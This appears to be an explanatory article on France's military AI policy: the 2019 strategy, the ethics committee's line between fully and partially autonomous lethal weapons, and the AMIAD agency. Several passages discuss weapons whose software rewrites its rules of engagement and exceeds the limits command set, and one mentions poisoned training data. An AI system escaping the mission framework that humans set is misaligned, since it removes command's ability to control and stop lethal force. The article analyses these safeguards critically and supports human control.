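# French military AI: the defence strategy, the AMIAD agency and the doctrine on autonomous weapons

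## The 2019 strategy: why France wanted military AI and on what terms

France has had a strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in its armed forces since 2019. Florence Parly, then minister for the armed forces, outlined it on 5 April that year in a speech at Saclay, a research campus south of Paris, and a task force in her ministry published the full document in September. The strategy rests on France's commitments to put AI into all its military systems and never to deploy a weapon that makes life-and-death decisions outside all human control. French officials have spent much of the time since working out how to reconcile the two.

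### What military AI covers and which law applies

Most military AI is used outside weapons, to sort satellite images for intelligence analysts, suggest routes and plans to a commander, spot intruders in a network or predict when an engine part will fail. A smaller share is built into weapons, where it may help a crew see a target or may take over some of the steps that lead to the use of force. These steps, called critical functions, are identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. A missile that picks out which vehicle to hit performs a critical function, while one that only steers itself around a hill is autonomous in its navigation, which troubles few people. Engineers also use "critical" more loosely, for any function whose failure would do serious harm, and the French documents of 2019 often use the word in that sense.

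International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the people who use these systems. Three of its rules matter most for targeting. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians who take no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. Lawyers worry about letting a machine decide what is "excessive" or "feasible" because these decisions require judgement about a particular situation.

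Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which France joined in 2001, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can use it lawfully in the conditions it is designed for. They may approve it, reject it or restrict its use. Each state runs its own review, and no international body checks the result.

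Software that keeps learning is hard to assess under this procedure, because reviewers rely on how the weapon behaved in tests. In *Consultation « Futurium » sur l’intelligence artificielle de la Commission européenne* (2019), the French authorities recommended "at this stage" that systems should not learn during a mission where critical functions are concerned. The systems would record data, engineers would retrain them afterwards in increments, and each increment would go through qualification again. However, qualification is a technical acceptance procedure, and repeating it does not automatically lead to a new legal review.

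### Parly's argument

The strategy grew out of civilian policy. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues drew up the proposals for a national AI strategy in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* between September 2017 and March 2018, at the prime minister's request. Cédric Villani is a mathematician who then sat in parliament, and his team included an engineer from the defence procurement agency, the DGA. According to a summary by the French think tank IRIS, they predicted that the state would need to master AI to keep the upper hand over potential adversaries and hold its position among allies. President Emmanuel Macron endorsed their conclusions in spring 2018 and made defence one of four priority sectors, with health, transport and the environment.

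A year later Parly (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, gave the military version of the case. It has four steps:

1. AI is indispensable to operational superiority, because it lets forces understand a situation, decide and act faster and more accurately than an opponent.
2. The main military powers are already investing in it.
3. Staying out is therefore a risk that France cannot take, and the decisive moment is now.
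4. France will nonetheless use AI only within international law and under human responsibility.

Her evidence for the first step was uneven. She cited a 2016 simulated dogfight in which a program beat Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, but a win in a simulator is weak evidence about war. She also cited a 25% rise in aircraft availability that the US Air Force had announced after using AI in maintenance. If that figure is right, it is a real military gain, and achieving it doesn't require letting a machine choose targets.

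Finabel, an organisation of European armies, opens its paper *AI Opportunities and Conditions for EU Land Forces* (2019) with Vladimir Putin's September 2017 declaration that AI "is the future, not only for Russia". The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) ranked the United States and China as AI superpowers beyond the reach of any other country. It placed France in a second circle, with Germany, Britain, Israel and others, of states that had real assets but lacked critical mass.

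Rivals' spending is a weaker reason for France to invest than Parly made it sound. It shows that they expect a return, but it gives France a reason to invest only if being late is harmful and French money can buy something useful. The task force wrote that any falling behind would be irreversible, but also that AI was not yet mature enough to upset the balance of power and that the ministry would take most of its basic algorithms from open sources. A latecomer can download published algorithms, but it will lack years of its own radar and sonar recordings, and it will struggle to retrofit equipment with a service life of more than 50 years if the designers left no room for AI. The case for urgency is therefore good for data, skills and equipment design, but rather poor for algorithms.

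The task force accepted that France had little hope of matching the leading countries in AI, and proposed seeking superiority in niches, alone or with partners. Its better arguments for military AI don't require France to match any other country's budget. French forces fight in coalitions, so if allied systems exchange data through AI, French systems have to be able to take part. French forces also have to cope with an adversary's AI, whether or not they want any themselves.

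Another difficulty is that every other state can reason in the same way. The task force described escalation driven by fear of a technological surprise, the temptation to strike first, and progress too fast for diplomats to agree on confidence-building measures. In response, it supported international standards and talks, but did not suggest that France invest less. If a rival's investment in a technology were reason enough for France to follow, that would also justify following a rival into fully autonomous weapons, so Parly needed a separate reason for not developing them.

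### What "Terminator" excluded

Parly described SALA (*systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, or lethal autonomous weapons systems) as systems able to act without any form of human supervision, change the framework of the mission they had received, or even give themselves new missions. She then told her audience that "Terminator will not parade on 14 July," referring to the Bastille Day parade, where the French forces show their equipment. She said that no SALA existed in any theatre of operations and that France would refuse to entrust a life-or-death decision to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control.

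Parly said that such systems contradict French principles and have no operational interest for a state whose armies respect international law. She didn't argue for the second claim, but a plausible argument is that a commander wants to know what a weapon will do, so a weapon that rewrites its orders is a liability. Some of the strategy's own reasoning, however, favours more autonomy. Parly said that human action alone would be too slow against high-frequency cyberattacks. The task force valued autonomous functions especially for when communications fail or an enemy cuts them, which is also when a supervisor cannot step in. None of this requires a machine that sets its own missions, so it is consistent with Parly's promise, but it suggests that the military demand for autonomy stops just short of what she ruled out.

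The exclusion was narrow. Parly said French weapons would stay subordinate to human command, whatever their degree of automation "or even autonomy". This meant that people would define and validate the weapons' rules of operation, use and engagement, and would exercise sufficient control over them once deployed. She did not say how much control is sufficient, or that a person must approve each strike. She said France would not deploy the excluded systems, while the task force wrote that France did not plan to develop them. Both rejected a ban as the answer, and the task force called this position "realistic".

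A dispute with Brussels later that year shows more clearly how much this leaves open. The French authorities complained that an EU expert group had blurred autonomous weapons, which did not exist, with automated ones, which armies already used. They said the term SALA should exclude torpedoes and automated defence systems, for example. They feared that loose wording would cut military AI programmes off from European money. They also objected to a clause in the draft rules of the European Defence Fund, because its mention of autonomous weapons implied that armies had them. That clause withheld funds from weapons without "meaningful human control over the selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against people. Its test concerns critical functions, whereas Parly's concerns missions and rules. On the wording alone, a munition that a commander sends to a set area under set rules, and that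 then selects people to strike by itself, fails the European test but might well pass hers. The ministry's ethics committee considered that kind of weapon in 2021.

Parly laid down three principles for the weapons that France would build: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. She also strengthened the legal review of new armaments, bringing programme managers, military staffs and lawyers together to work on it. She said AI would not move any of the law's red lines and would help French forces respect them. That help is plausible for distinction, since a better picture of the ground makes it easier to tell a fighter from a bystander. It is less obvious for proportionality. Parly spoke of a proportionate "response" and the task force spoke of matching a weapon's effects to the threat, but the legal comparison is between civilian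 harm and military advantage. Software may improve the estimate of harm, but someone still has to decide whether that much harm is excessive.

### The roadmap

Parly named six priority fields for equipment. The task force added support services and gave examples for each.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision support and planning | Assigning routes to vehicles and replanning when the terrain or threat changes |
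| Collaborative combat | Radios that find and reuse free frequencies within a coalition |
| Cyberdefence and influence | Telling an attack from normal network activity |
| Logistics and maintenance | Servicing each vehicle according to its actual wear |
| Intelligence | A first filter on masses of images and messages |
| Robotics and autonomy | Robots that divide up the points to inspect on a guarded site |
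| Administration and health | Processing invoices; monitoring crew fatigue |

Weapons appear mainly under collaborative combat, not as a separate item. The task force wanted AI to shorten reaction times there and even to prepare the allocation of "effectors", a military term that includes weapons.

The strategy applied four guiding principles to all these fields: freedom of action and interoperability with allies; AI that is trustworthy, controlled and responsible; systems that are resilient and open to upgrades; and a core of sovereign technology. Resilience included a requirement that units train to carry out their missions with minimal AI in case it failed. Sovereignty meant that France should not depend on technology it did not control, in a market that American and Chinese companies dominated.

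Trustworthy AI meant that engineers would analyse the risks of every application at the design stage, identify its most critical functions, and set the required level of confidence accordingly. For a highly critical function, they might allow only certain techniques or require a person to validate results at fixed points in the processing chain. The concern was as much technical as ethical. Parly mentioned systems that a piece of sticky tape could confuse. The task force conceded that existing standards for safety-critical software did not suit neural networks, the technique behind most of the recent progress, so the ministry had no settled method for providing the assurance it promised.

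To coordinate this work, the ministry created a defence AI cell, the CCIAD, with about ten experts inside the Defence Innovation Agency. The cell was at the centre of a network of AI coordinators from the services and directorates, and a wider network of people running individual projects. A separate ministerial commission continued to govern data, which Parly had called one of the fuels of AI. She also promised a standing ethics committee, which she inaugurated on 10 January 2020 (Parly, 2020, *Lancement du comité d’éthique de la Défense*).

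The budget was €100 million a year from 2019 to 2025 for what Parly called the core of AI, with more for weapons programmes that would include AI. The task force put total spending on equipment and upstream studies at more than €700 million, and separately put the studies at nearly €430 million. Parly had announced 50 recruitments in 2018 and now raised the figure to 200 specialists by 2023. The task force estimated a need for about 80 in 2020, with 130 of the 200 working at the DGA.

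### Two years on

In a speech at the Creil air base on 10 May 2021, published by the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, Parly said the ministry had recruited 73 young AI specialists since 2019 and was keeping its target of 200. It had invested €102 million in 2020 and planned more than €110 million for 2021, so annual spending was on course. But for the whole period to 2025 she gave a figure of "more than half a billion" euros, well under the task force's €700 million. She did not explain the difference, and the two totals may count different things.

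She could also point to research partnerships and a second version of the guide to specifying and qualifying AI systems, which the ministry had shared with industry. Krajecki and Serfaty, who worked on AI at the Defence Innovation Agency, dated the agreements with the computer science institute INRIA to December 2019 and with the national research centre CNRS to September 2020 in *L’Intelligence Artificielle dans les systèmes de défense* (2021). More than 100 small and medium-sized French companies were contributing, and nearly 35% of AI investment in 2019 and 2020 involved such companies and laboratories.

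The main technical project was Artemis, a sovereign platform for processing masses of military data. Parly said its demonstrators had given very encouraging results on soldiers' health records, equipment fleets, maritime surveillance and cyberdefence. The 2019 roadmap scheduled Artemis to enter production in 2021, but in May of that year she announced only that the ministry was ready to move towards preparing an industrial phase, with a joint venture of the French companies Thales and Atos.

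Parly did not present this as a delay or name any programme as too slow. She said more generally that the ministry now had to go "faster and harder", because the largest military powers were spending billions and some competitors might have fewer scruples than France. In the same speech, she again rejected "killer robots". The ministry's next AI strategy came on 8 March 2024, followed on 1 May by a dedicated agency, AMIAD, according to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025).

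## The ethics committee's line between fully and partially autonomous weapons

Parly's 2019 pledge did not specify how much human control is sufficient. When she inaugurated the Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) in January 2020, she asked it for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons, which it delivered on 29 April 2021. The committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) distinguishes SALA, fully autonomous weapons that France should refuse completely, from SALIA (*systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie*), lethal weapons with partial autonomy that France may use under conditions. The English version calls them LAWS and PALWS.

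### The committee and its influence

The minister appoints the 18 members for three-year terms, renewable once. Bernard Pêcheur, a retired section president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has chaired the committee since 2020. In 2021 the other members included a former chief of the defence staff, a neurologist, a historian, an aerospace research engineer and the president of a banking group. At least half of the 18 were serving or retired officers or worked for the ministry, and the list included nobody from groups campaigning for a ban. The members knew how armies work, but they were unlikely to recommend anything the general staff could not accept.

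The committee has only an advisory role. Its job, Pêcheur told deputies in December 2025, is to explain ethical challenges and propose options, not to punish misconduct (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2025). The government nonetheless adopted the committee's 2021 distinction as policy. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026) records Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist deputy and rapporteur for a 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons, saying that the government had built its doctrine on the committee's opinion. The armed forces ministry also used the distinction in March 2026, when it replied to a written question from the deputy Tabarot, *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*. It said France wanted to prohibit fully autonomous systems whose compatibility with international law nobody could guarantee, and to regulate SALIA. In that reply, the ministry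 endorsed the distinction but did not commit to the 25 guidelines that came with it.

### The two definitions

The Defence Ethics Committee disliked the word "autonomous", because people write the rules that any machine follows. It therefore borrowed the meaning used in robotics, where an autonomous object computes and performs non-trivial actions in a changing environment, independently of any other agent but within its specifications. Paragraph 52 of the opinion applies this to weapons. A SALA has three features:

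1. Its programming makes it capable of changing its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets.
2. These changes can go beyond the framework of use, meaning the target, area, time limits, constraints and rules of engagement that command has set.
3. It can compute decisions and act on them without any assessment of the situation by human command.

A weapon must have all three to be a SALA. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so one with this software is a SALA even if its owner never uses the capability.

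The definition of a SALIA has four parts:

1. It is a lethal weapon system that integrates automation and software.
2. Command can assign it the computation and execution of tasks in critical functions, including engagement, after assessing the situation and under its own responsibility.
3. The assignment has limits in space and time, and conditions.
4. Technical safeguards or built-in characteristics prevent failures and misuse, and prevent command from giving up its duties of situation assessment and reporting.

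The committee's definition of SALIA does not require a person to approve each shot, although Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, described these systems as leaving the final decision to engage to a human. The committee's suggested questions for legal reviewers include whether a system should be able to open fire without human intervention.

Three other kinds of system fall outside both definitions. A remotely operated system, such as a Reaper drone, has a crew that performs all its main tasks from a distance. An automated weapon has no robotic decision-making functions, or automates only low-level tasks such as holding altitude. A decision-support system may identify and classify targets, but a person then decides whether to engage, so the committee did not consider it lethal in itself.

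The two definitions also leave a gap. If soldiers switch on a weapon with fixed rules and leave it running, and command has neither assessed the situation nor set a time limit, the weapon does not meet the definition of a SALIA. It is not a SALA either, because it cannot change its rules. The guidelines forbid this use, but the refusal of SALA does not cover it.

### From a naval mine to a drone swarm

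The committee classed an underwater mine that detects a warship and the proximity fuze of an air-to-air missile as automated. Each has one main sensor and one main reaction. The mine kills without anyone watching, and it probably distinguishes targets less well than a good partially autonomous weapon (SALIA, in the French acronym) would. The committee's conditions don't apply to the mine because it is simple, but its simplicity has little to do with how much harm it can do.

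Phalanx, a gun system that defends US Navy ships, is harder to classify. Once in service, it detects, classifies and engages incoming threats without human intervention, within a limited framework set in advance. The committee discussed it among the risks of SALIA but never expressly classified it. By the committee's definitions, it looks like a SALIA, provided that an officer assesses the situation before switching it on. If it shot down a friendly aircraft, investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in that environment, whether they knew the risk, and whether the designers had documented that risk.

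One reason the committee gave for wanting SALIA was that a swarm of small armed drones might attack a strategic position. The following hypothetical defence of an air base shows where the line between the two categories falls.

| Set-up | Category |
|---|---|
| A gunner in a bunker aims and fires the gun by remote control | Remotely operated |
| Software ranks the incoming drones and an officer orders each shot | Decision support |
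| The gun fires at anything that crosses a radar beam | Automated |
| Software compares radar and camera data, classifies each object, chooses the order of targets and fires. An officer has assessed the situation and limited it to uncrewed aircraft within 3 km for two hours | SALIA |
| The same software requests a 5 km limit and the officer approves it | SALIA |
| The same software runs indefinitely, and nobody assesses the situation | Neither SALIA nor SALA |
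| After an update, the software can add targets and extend its own range. It fires at the drones' operators 8 km away, and nobody in command has assessed the situation | SALA |

Turning an automated weapon into a partially autonomous one (SALIA) requires new software to choose among targets and new orders to set the framework. Turning a SALIA into a fully autonomous weapon (SALA) requires a further change to the software. Careless orders alone can produce a badly supervised weapon, but not a SALA.

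The committee accepted that a SALIA might contain learning software capable of changing its rules during a mission. Such a weapon would count as a SALA only if the changes went beyond the framework, so the classification depends heavily on how wide the framework is. If an officer authorised fire on "hostile forces" across a whole province for a month, few changes would exceed it. The committee required limits but set no maximum area or duration.

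### Whether the reasons for refusing SALA also count against SALIA

The committee rejected the manufacture and export of SALA as well as their use, and gave four reasons. Two of them support drawing the line between SALA and SALIA. A weapon that rewrites its orders breaks the chain of command, since nobody in the chain gave the order it carries out. It also conflicts with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces. Pêcheur told deputies that the Constitutional Council had recognised this principle in 2014 and 2015, in decisions that limited soldiers' elected mandates and some of their rights as citizens. Applying it to a weapon is therefore a stretch, but a reasonable one, because a president who cannot redirect or stop a force does not control it. A SALIA avoids both problems as long as it stays within its orders and command can reach it. If an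 enemy jams the link, it still follows the last orders it received, but nobody can withdraw them.

The argument from IHL also applies to a SALIA that selects people as targets, whether or not it can change its rules. The committee gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build but childlike features. The right decision depends on context, rules of engagement and faint signals that are very hard to program. Command can reduce this problem by restricting the weapon to an area without civilians or to missile and drone targets, but the committee did not limit SALIA to those targets.

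The remaining reason is military ethics: honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity. The committee feared that giving a machine the task of opening fire could cause an identity crisis in the armed forces. A SALIA may also have that task, yet the committee held that using one is not in itself contrary to military honour. It can defend the distinction on the grounds that an officer sets the SALIA's limits and answers for the result. The officer's role reduces the ethical problem, but the committee still listed the acceptability of force without human intervention among the risks of SALIA.

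### Benefits, risks and guarantees

The committee accepted SALIA because of five benefits, which it called performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence. Performance mostly means coping with speed and numbers, since a swarm or a hypersonic missile may leave no time to approve each interception. Pertinence covers handling more sensor data than a crew can absorb and getting through heavily defended areas. Precision means fewer errors in identifying targets and better estimates of collateral damage. Protection means keeping soldiers away from dangers such as roadside bombs and contaminated ground, and permanence means watching an area for longer than people can. The committee gave no test results for any of these benefits. Speed is the most convincing, while precision depends on how well a particular system recognises targets, which only trials can show.

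Speed also creates some of the main risks. As reactions get faster, fewer people take part in the process, and those who remain may trust the machine blindly or lose the ability to take over. Learning software can produce results that nobody can explain, and an attacker may poison its training data or take control of the weapon. Political leaders may use force more readily when none of their own soldiers are in danger. After an accident, it may be hard to establish who was responsible among the designers, commanders and operators.

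Against these risks the committee set five guarantees: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. In practice, they mean a clear chain of responsibility, risk analysis with feedback from operations, legal review throughout the weapon's life, training, and qualified software under national control. Many of the 25 guidelines deal with research, doctrine and training. These seven do most to restrict the weapon itself:

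- **G5:** Command evaluates the consequences of every lethal action. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it.
- **G6:** Command sets a framework for each mission. The weapon never operates without one and has no capacity to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes.
- **G7:** In an emergency, the chain of command receives an alert and must explicitly validate any new framework.
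- **G8:** One SALIA cannot give another a mission outside the initial framework without prior validation, which matters for swarms.
- **G9:** Someone must clearly specify the conditions under which a weapon may keep learning during a mission.
- **G17:** Designers build in mechanisms for keeping human control, including emergency deactivation "if necessary".
- **G18:** Critical functions go through a defined qualification process that also allows investigation after an incident. Changing a weapon's field of employment requires a regulated procedure.

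G6 matters most because it turns the definition into a design requirement. G9 is the weakest because the committee asked only for conditions, even though it preferred offline learning, as the French authorities had in 2019. G17 leaves the choice of mechanism open, with options including a permanent link, geographical tracking, an abort command and self-destruction if the link fails. None of the seven guidelines sets a figure for reliability or for the time a supervisor needs to intervene.

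### Objections to the line

Critics can say that France has given up only a weapon that no army wants. Two deputies had already come close to saying so in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), which concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were of no interest to the forces, since no army wanted "Rambo or Terminator" in its ranks. The committee replied that such weapons were possible in the medium term, and that terrorists or less scrupulous states might seek them even if they endangered their own troops. It could also point to the conditions on SALIA, which restrict weapons that France does want. This is a fair defence of the opinion as a whole, but France still gives up little by refusing fully autonomous weapons, and the real restraint is in guidelines that the committee has no power to enforce.

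Which weapons count as SALA depends heavily on the wording of the definition. De Ganay and Gouttefarde's definition, as the committee quoted it, covers weapons "capable of choosing and engaging a target on their own without human intervention" in a changing environment. This includes weapons that cannot change their rules. Read literally, it would cover the air base's SALIA and probably Phalanx, although the two deputies held that no SALA yet existed. The committee also acknowledged that the International Committee of the Red Cross counts as autonomous some weapons that French military doctrine calls semi-autonomous. A ban on the wider class would restrict France much more, since it could cover defences that ships already carry.

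Pribetich objected instead that the criterion was too formal and easy to get round, because states could build weapons just below the threshold and quickly make them more autonomous in wartime. The committee had partly anticipated this. Its fifth principle is that the line cannot depend solely on people using a weapon properly, so technical and organisational safeguards must also maintain it. This is the right answer for a designer, but it is less reassuring for other states, which would have to inspect the software to know whether the safeguards were real. France's own record suggests that its policy could also change. *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*, an article published by Theatrum Belli, recalls that France first refused to arm its drones and then changed its mind, and asks how long its refusal of SALA will last.

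Paragraph 55 of the opinion strengthens this worry. There the committee described a SALA as software that can exceed the limits of its mission, then added that overriding the specifications might, in exceptional cases, bring an operational advantage and be "an acceptable option to military command". If an officer must approve the override first, this is the emergency procedure of G7 and the weapon remains a SALIA. If the weapon may exceed its limits and command accepts the result afterwards, the committee has allowed the kind of weapon it refused. G6 and the reference to command both support the first reading. But the committee did not specify when the approval has to come, and it should have, because this is an exception to a supposedly absolute refusal.

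The exclusion of decision support matters more than it may have seemed in 2021. In a July 2026 debate at the Assemblée nationale, Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, cited research on Lavender and Gospel, programs that the Israeli army used to designate targets. People sometimes approved the proposed strikes in twenty seconds. Such programs fall outside the 2021 categories because a person gives the final approval, but approval that quick may add little to the program's selection. The committee had said that decision support raised ethical questions for later work. It issued an opinion on combatants' digital environment in April 2022 and returned to decision support more fully in 2025.

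### The 2025 opinion and the dispute over automation

The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* contains nine principles and 12 recommendations. Pribetich dated it to 14 January 2025, while a parliamentary amendment gave 12 February, just after the Paris AI summit. Most likely, the committee issued it in January and the ministry published it in February.

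It covers all military AI, from pilot training to intelligence. The committee wrote that when AI supplies the elements of a decision, humans must still decide whether to accept or refuse risk. An officer must be free to depart from the machine's proposal and to treat doubt as legitimate. This partly fills the gap on decision support, but the committee set no minimum time for checking a target. Its list of possible uses also includes help with targeting "or even targeting", and help with combat decisions or even the decisions themselves.

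Recommendation 6 caused the dispute. The committee reasoned that the acceptable degree of automation depends on the circumstances, so AI should, where appropriate, let command "and its delegates" vary the automation of certain functions. It had in mind saturation attacks, automated enemy systems and high-intensity combat, where forces need to react fast and in large numbers. At the air base, an officer might let the gun fire by itself during a swarm attack, then require approval for each shot when a friendly helicopter was due.

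Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n°AE1*, argued that this seemed to compromise on France's earlier refusal of total autonomy. They cited Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs the centre on the geopolitics of technology at Ifri, a French research institute, as observing that the line had shifted. They put phrases about flexible automation in quotation marks, but these paraphrase recommendation 6 rather than quote it. In the debate, Saintoul went further and said that the committee's original position had excluded giving weapons autonomy. Pribetich replied that the new opinion continued the 2021 line and did not specifically concern autonomous weapons. He still supported the amendment, which passed and added a reference to the 2025 opinion to the resolution.

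The text supports Pribetich more than the critics. The 2021 opinion had already accepted partial autonomy in critical functions and left command to define the degree of control for each piece of equipment and context. Recommendation 6 does not allow a machine to choose its own level of automation. The critics are right, though, that in 2025 the committee did not restate the refusal of SALA and set no upper limit on the automation that command may select. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green deputy, complained in the same debate that French doctrine was unclear about variable automation, and Pribetich agreed that parliament should help define it.

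The design of the equipment is a more serious concern than the wording, because a weapon with adjustable automation must already contain the software for its highest setting. In 2021 the committee wanted safeguards that did not depend solely on proper use. Recommendation 6, however, relies on the judgement of command and its delegates, who will be under the most pressure to raise the setting during a saturation attack.

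## AMIAD: the agency that builds and deploys the ministry's AI

Since May 2024 the ministry has had its own engineers to write software of this kind, at the Ministerial Agency for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (AMIAD). Its first director, Bertrand Rondepierre, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier contributed to the defence part of the Villani report. The agency makes tools for offices and headquarters as well as for weapons. It also leads Pendragon, a planned unit of armed robots that will probably be the first public test of French policy on autonomous weapons.

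### Why the ministry wanted an agency

By early 2024 the Ministère des Armées had listed about 400 uses for AI. According to its January 2025 press kit, *L’IA enjeux de défense*, they ranged from simple ideas to systems that the forces were already using. Few had reached weapons. In an interview published by the ministry, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, conceded that its ability to put AI into production for weapon systems had been "quite limited". Production is the step after a successful experiment, when engineers make the software run on real equipment, get it through security approval and keep it working.

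At a hearing on 29 January 2025, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), the deputy Édouard Bénard complained that Artemis, the data platform that Parly had hoped to industrialise in 2021, still had no concrete results. Rondepierre, who had designed the project in 2015, accepted blame and said that the technology had probably not been mature enough. Immature technology explains a slow start, but not why deputies were still waiting for results ten years later.

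More broadly, he thought the ministry had outsourced too much. It needed staff who could build an AI product, or at least judge one, because its data are secret and cannot circulate freely among suppliers. This is a good argument for hiring engineers, but the rules on defence secrets were also an obstacle. Rondepierre told the same deputies that these rules were still designed for paper documents locked in safes. Intelligence, tactical and logistics data therefore sat in separate systems with different classifications, and he expected bringing them together to be his main problem in 2025.

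A ministerial instruction dated 18 January 2024 set out the new strategy. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, presented it in March and called AI a "game changer". A decree of 23 April created AMIAD and came into force on 1 May. Parly had created a cell to coordinate projects, but Lecornu wanted an organisation that would also build AI.

### Status, staff, money and computing

AMIAD is a *service à compétence nationale*, a part of the state administration with a nationwide remit, and it reports directly to the minister. Its main site is at Bruz, near Rennes, next to a DGA technical centre. It also has researchers at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau and a small office in Paris.

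About fifty experts from existing ministry teams formed the core of AMIAD. The agency had 105 staff on 1 January 2025 and planned for 300 by the end of 2026, with 250 in the technical hub and 50 in research. Rondepierre wanted about thirty of them to be serving military personnel on postings of two or three years, mostly from operational jobs, so that future commanders would know what the products can do. He said he could not match private-sector salaries but that pay no longer prevented him from hiring.

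Figures for the budget differ. The chair of the defence committee spoke of more than €2 billion for defence AI by 2030, and Rondepierre of €1.8 billion. Over seven years, either figure averages well above Parly's €100 million a year, although hers may not cover the same things. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* put the agency's own budget at €300 million. If that is an annual sum, AMIAD would take up nearly all of the €2 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Rondepierre's statement that much of the money stayed with the DGA.

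The ministry ordered Asgard, a classified supercomputer, from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French operator Orange. It stands at Mont-Valérien, in the western suburbs of Paris, and the ministry describes it as the most powerful classified supercomputer in Europe. It can handle data classified up to "secret spécial France". The ministry could not previously handle such data on this scale. By June 2026 engineers were using Asgard to train models on classified data, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026).

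Rondepierre said in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defence in a reasonable time would take up all of the ministry's computer, and that the machine it was then buying would be obsolete within a few years.

### What AMIAD controls and what it does not

The DGA runs France's armament programmes and buys the equipment. The Defence Innovation Agency (AID) supports early research and looks for useful ideas in laboratories and start-ups. AMIAD builds AI products or has others build them, advises on the AI in other people's programmes and steers the research that AID helps to fund. The Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024) makes AMIAD's director the ministry's technical authority on defence AI.

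AMIAD therefore influences many programmes that it does not run. Frank Giletti, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National, pointed out at the 2025 hearing that European companies had spent more than a decade on demonstrators of uncrewed combat aircraft without putting one into service. He asked how much of the €700 million in the draft 2025 budget line for such an aircraft would go to AI. Rondepierre answered that the programme belonged to the DGA. He wanted to try the flight algorithms in the air force's simulators and then in real aircraft, but could not give a date.

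Equipment design also constrains AMIAD, which can write a better detection program but cannot install it on a manufacturer's closed system. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported on 2 November that the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses to force manufacturers to accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. Such clauses may matter more than any single AMIAD product, though they will help new contracts more than equipment already in service.

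Anne Le Hénanff, a centrist deputy, worried about yet another layer of administration, because the ministry was also setting up a commissariat for all its digital services. Rondepierre replied that AMIAD would eventually join the commissariat, but not before the end of 2026. He said the agency would benefit, because he was spending time on hosting and networks that another body could run.

AMIAD also assesses some of its own work, a less noticed problem. One of its cells evaluates the conformity of the products the agency delivers, and its technical hub can certify defence AI products. This saves time and keeps scarce experts together, but the people who check a weapon's software should not answer to the director who has promised to deliver it. The legal review of new weapons is a separate safeguard, although its reviewers will depend on technical evidence. Rondepierre said that AI did not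 call the review into question but changed the kind of proof engineers have to supply.

### Systems that help a person see, hear and aim

DeMAIA detects enemy vehicles in video from the sights of vehicles in the army's Scorpion programme, which includes the Griffon troop carrier, and alerts the crew at the first signs of danger. The crew decides whether the alert is right and how to respond. The Ministère des Armées presented DeMAIA in its January 2025 press kit as a solution that AMIAD had put in place, but did not give the number of vehicles using it or the false-alarm rate. That rate matters because crews will ignore the alerts if too many are false, and may stop looking for themselves if almost none are.

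The navy uses AI to help its *oreilles d'or* ("golden ears"), the specialists who identify ships and submarines by their sound. The software sorts the recordings and directs the analysts to the signals worth examining, and the analysts identify them. This is probably the easiest use to defend, because there is far more sound than people can listen to and a human expert still examines whatever the software passes on. The main risk is that the software discards a recording of a submarine.

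AMIAD also worked with the army's technical section on Proteus, a 20 mm anti-aircraft gun with a camera and a computer. The software predicts where a small drone will be and proposes where to aim. The army showed the gun at an exercise on the Larzac plateau, and Rondepierre said the service chiefs seemed rather satisfied. As long as a gunner decides whether to fire, Proteus is not a partially autonomous weapon (SALIA) under the ethics committee's definition. But most of the difficult software already exists, and letting the computer fire would be a fairly small technical step.

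Arcadia is a command-and-control system meant for headquarters, software that commanders use to follow a battle and send orders. It was still a project in October 2026, and the companies involved include the French AI company Mistral, Thales and the engine and electronics maker Safran. Commanders keep the decisions they have now if Arcadia only combines reports into a map and drafts plans, but if it also ranks targets, it raises the problem of hasty approval that Saintoul described in the Israeli case.

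### Pendragon

Pendragon goes much further. The ministry describes it as the French army's first autonomous robotic unit, which will eventually have 75 drones and ground robots working together to reach a military objective. AMIAD runs it with the army's Future Combat Command. Under an earlier programme, Vulcain, the army had planned to bring robots with AI onto the battlefield by 2040. Revue Conflits' *« What was expected for 2030 or 2035 will arrive much sooner »* reported that the war in Ukraine had changed the timetable. At that stage, Pendragon was to have only about twenty machines.

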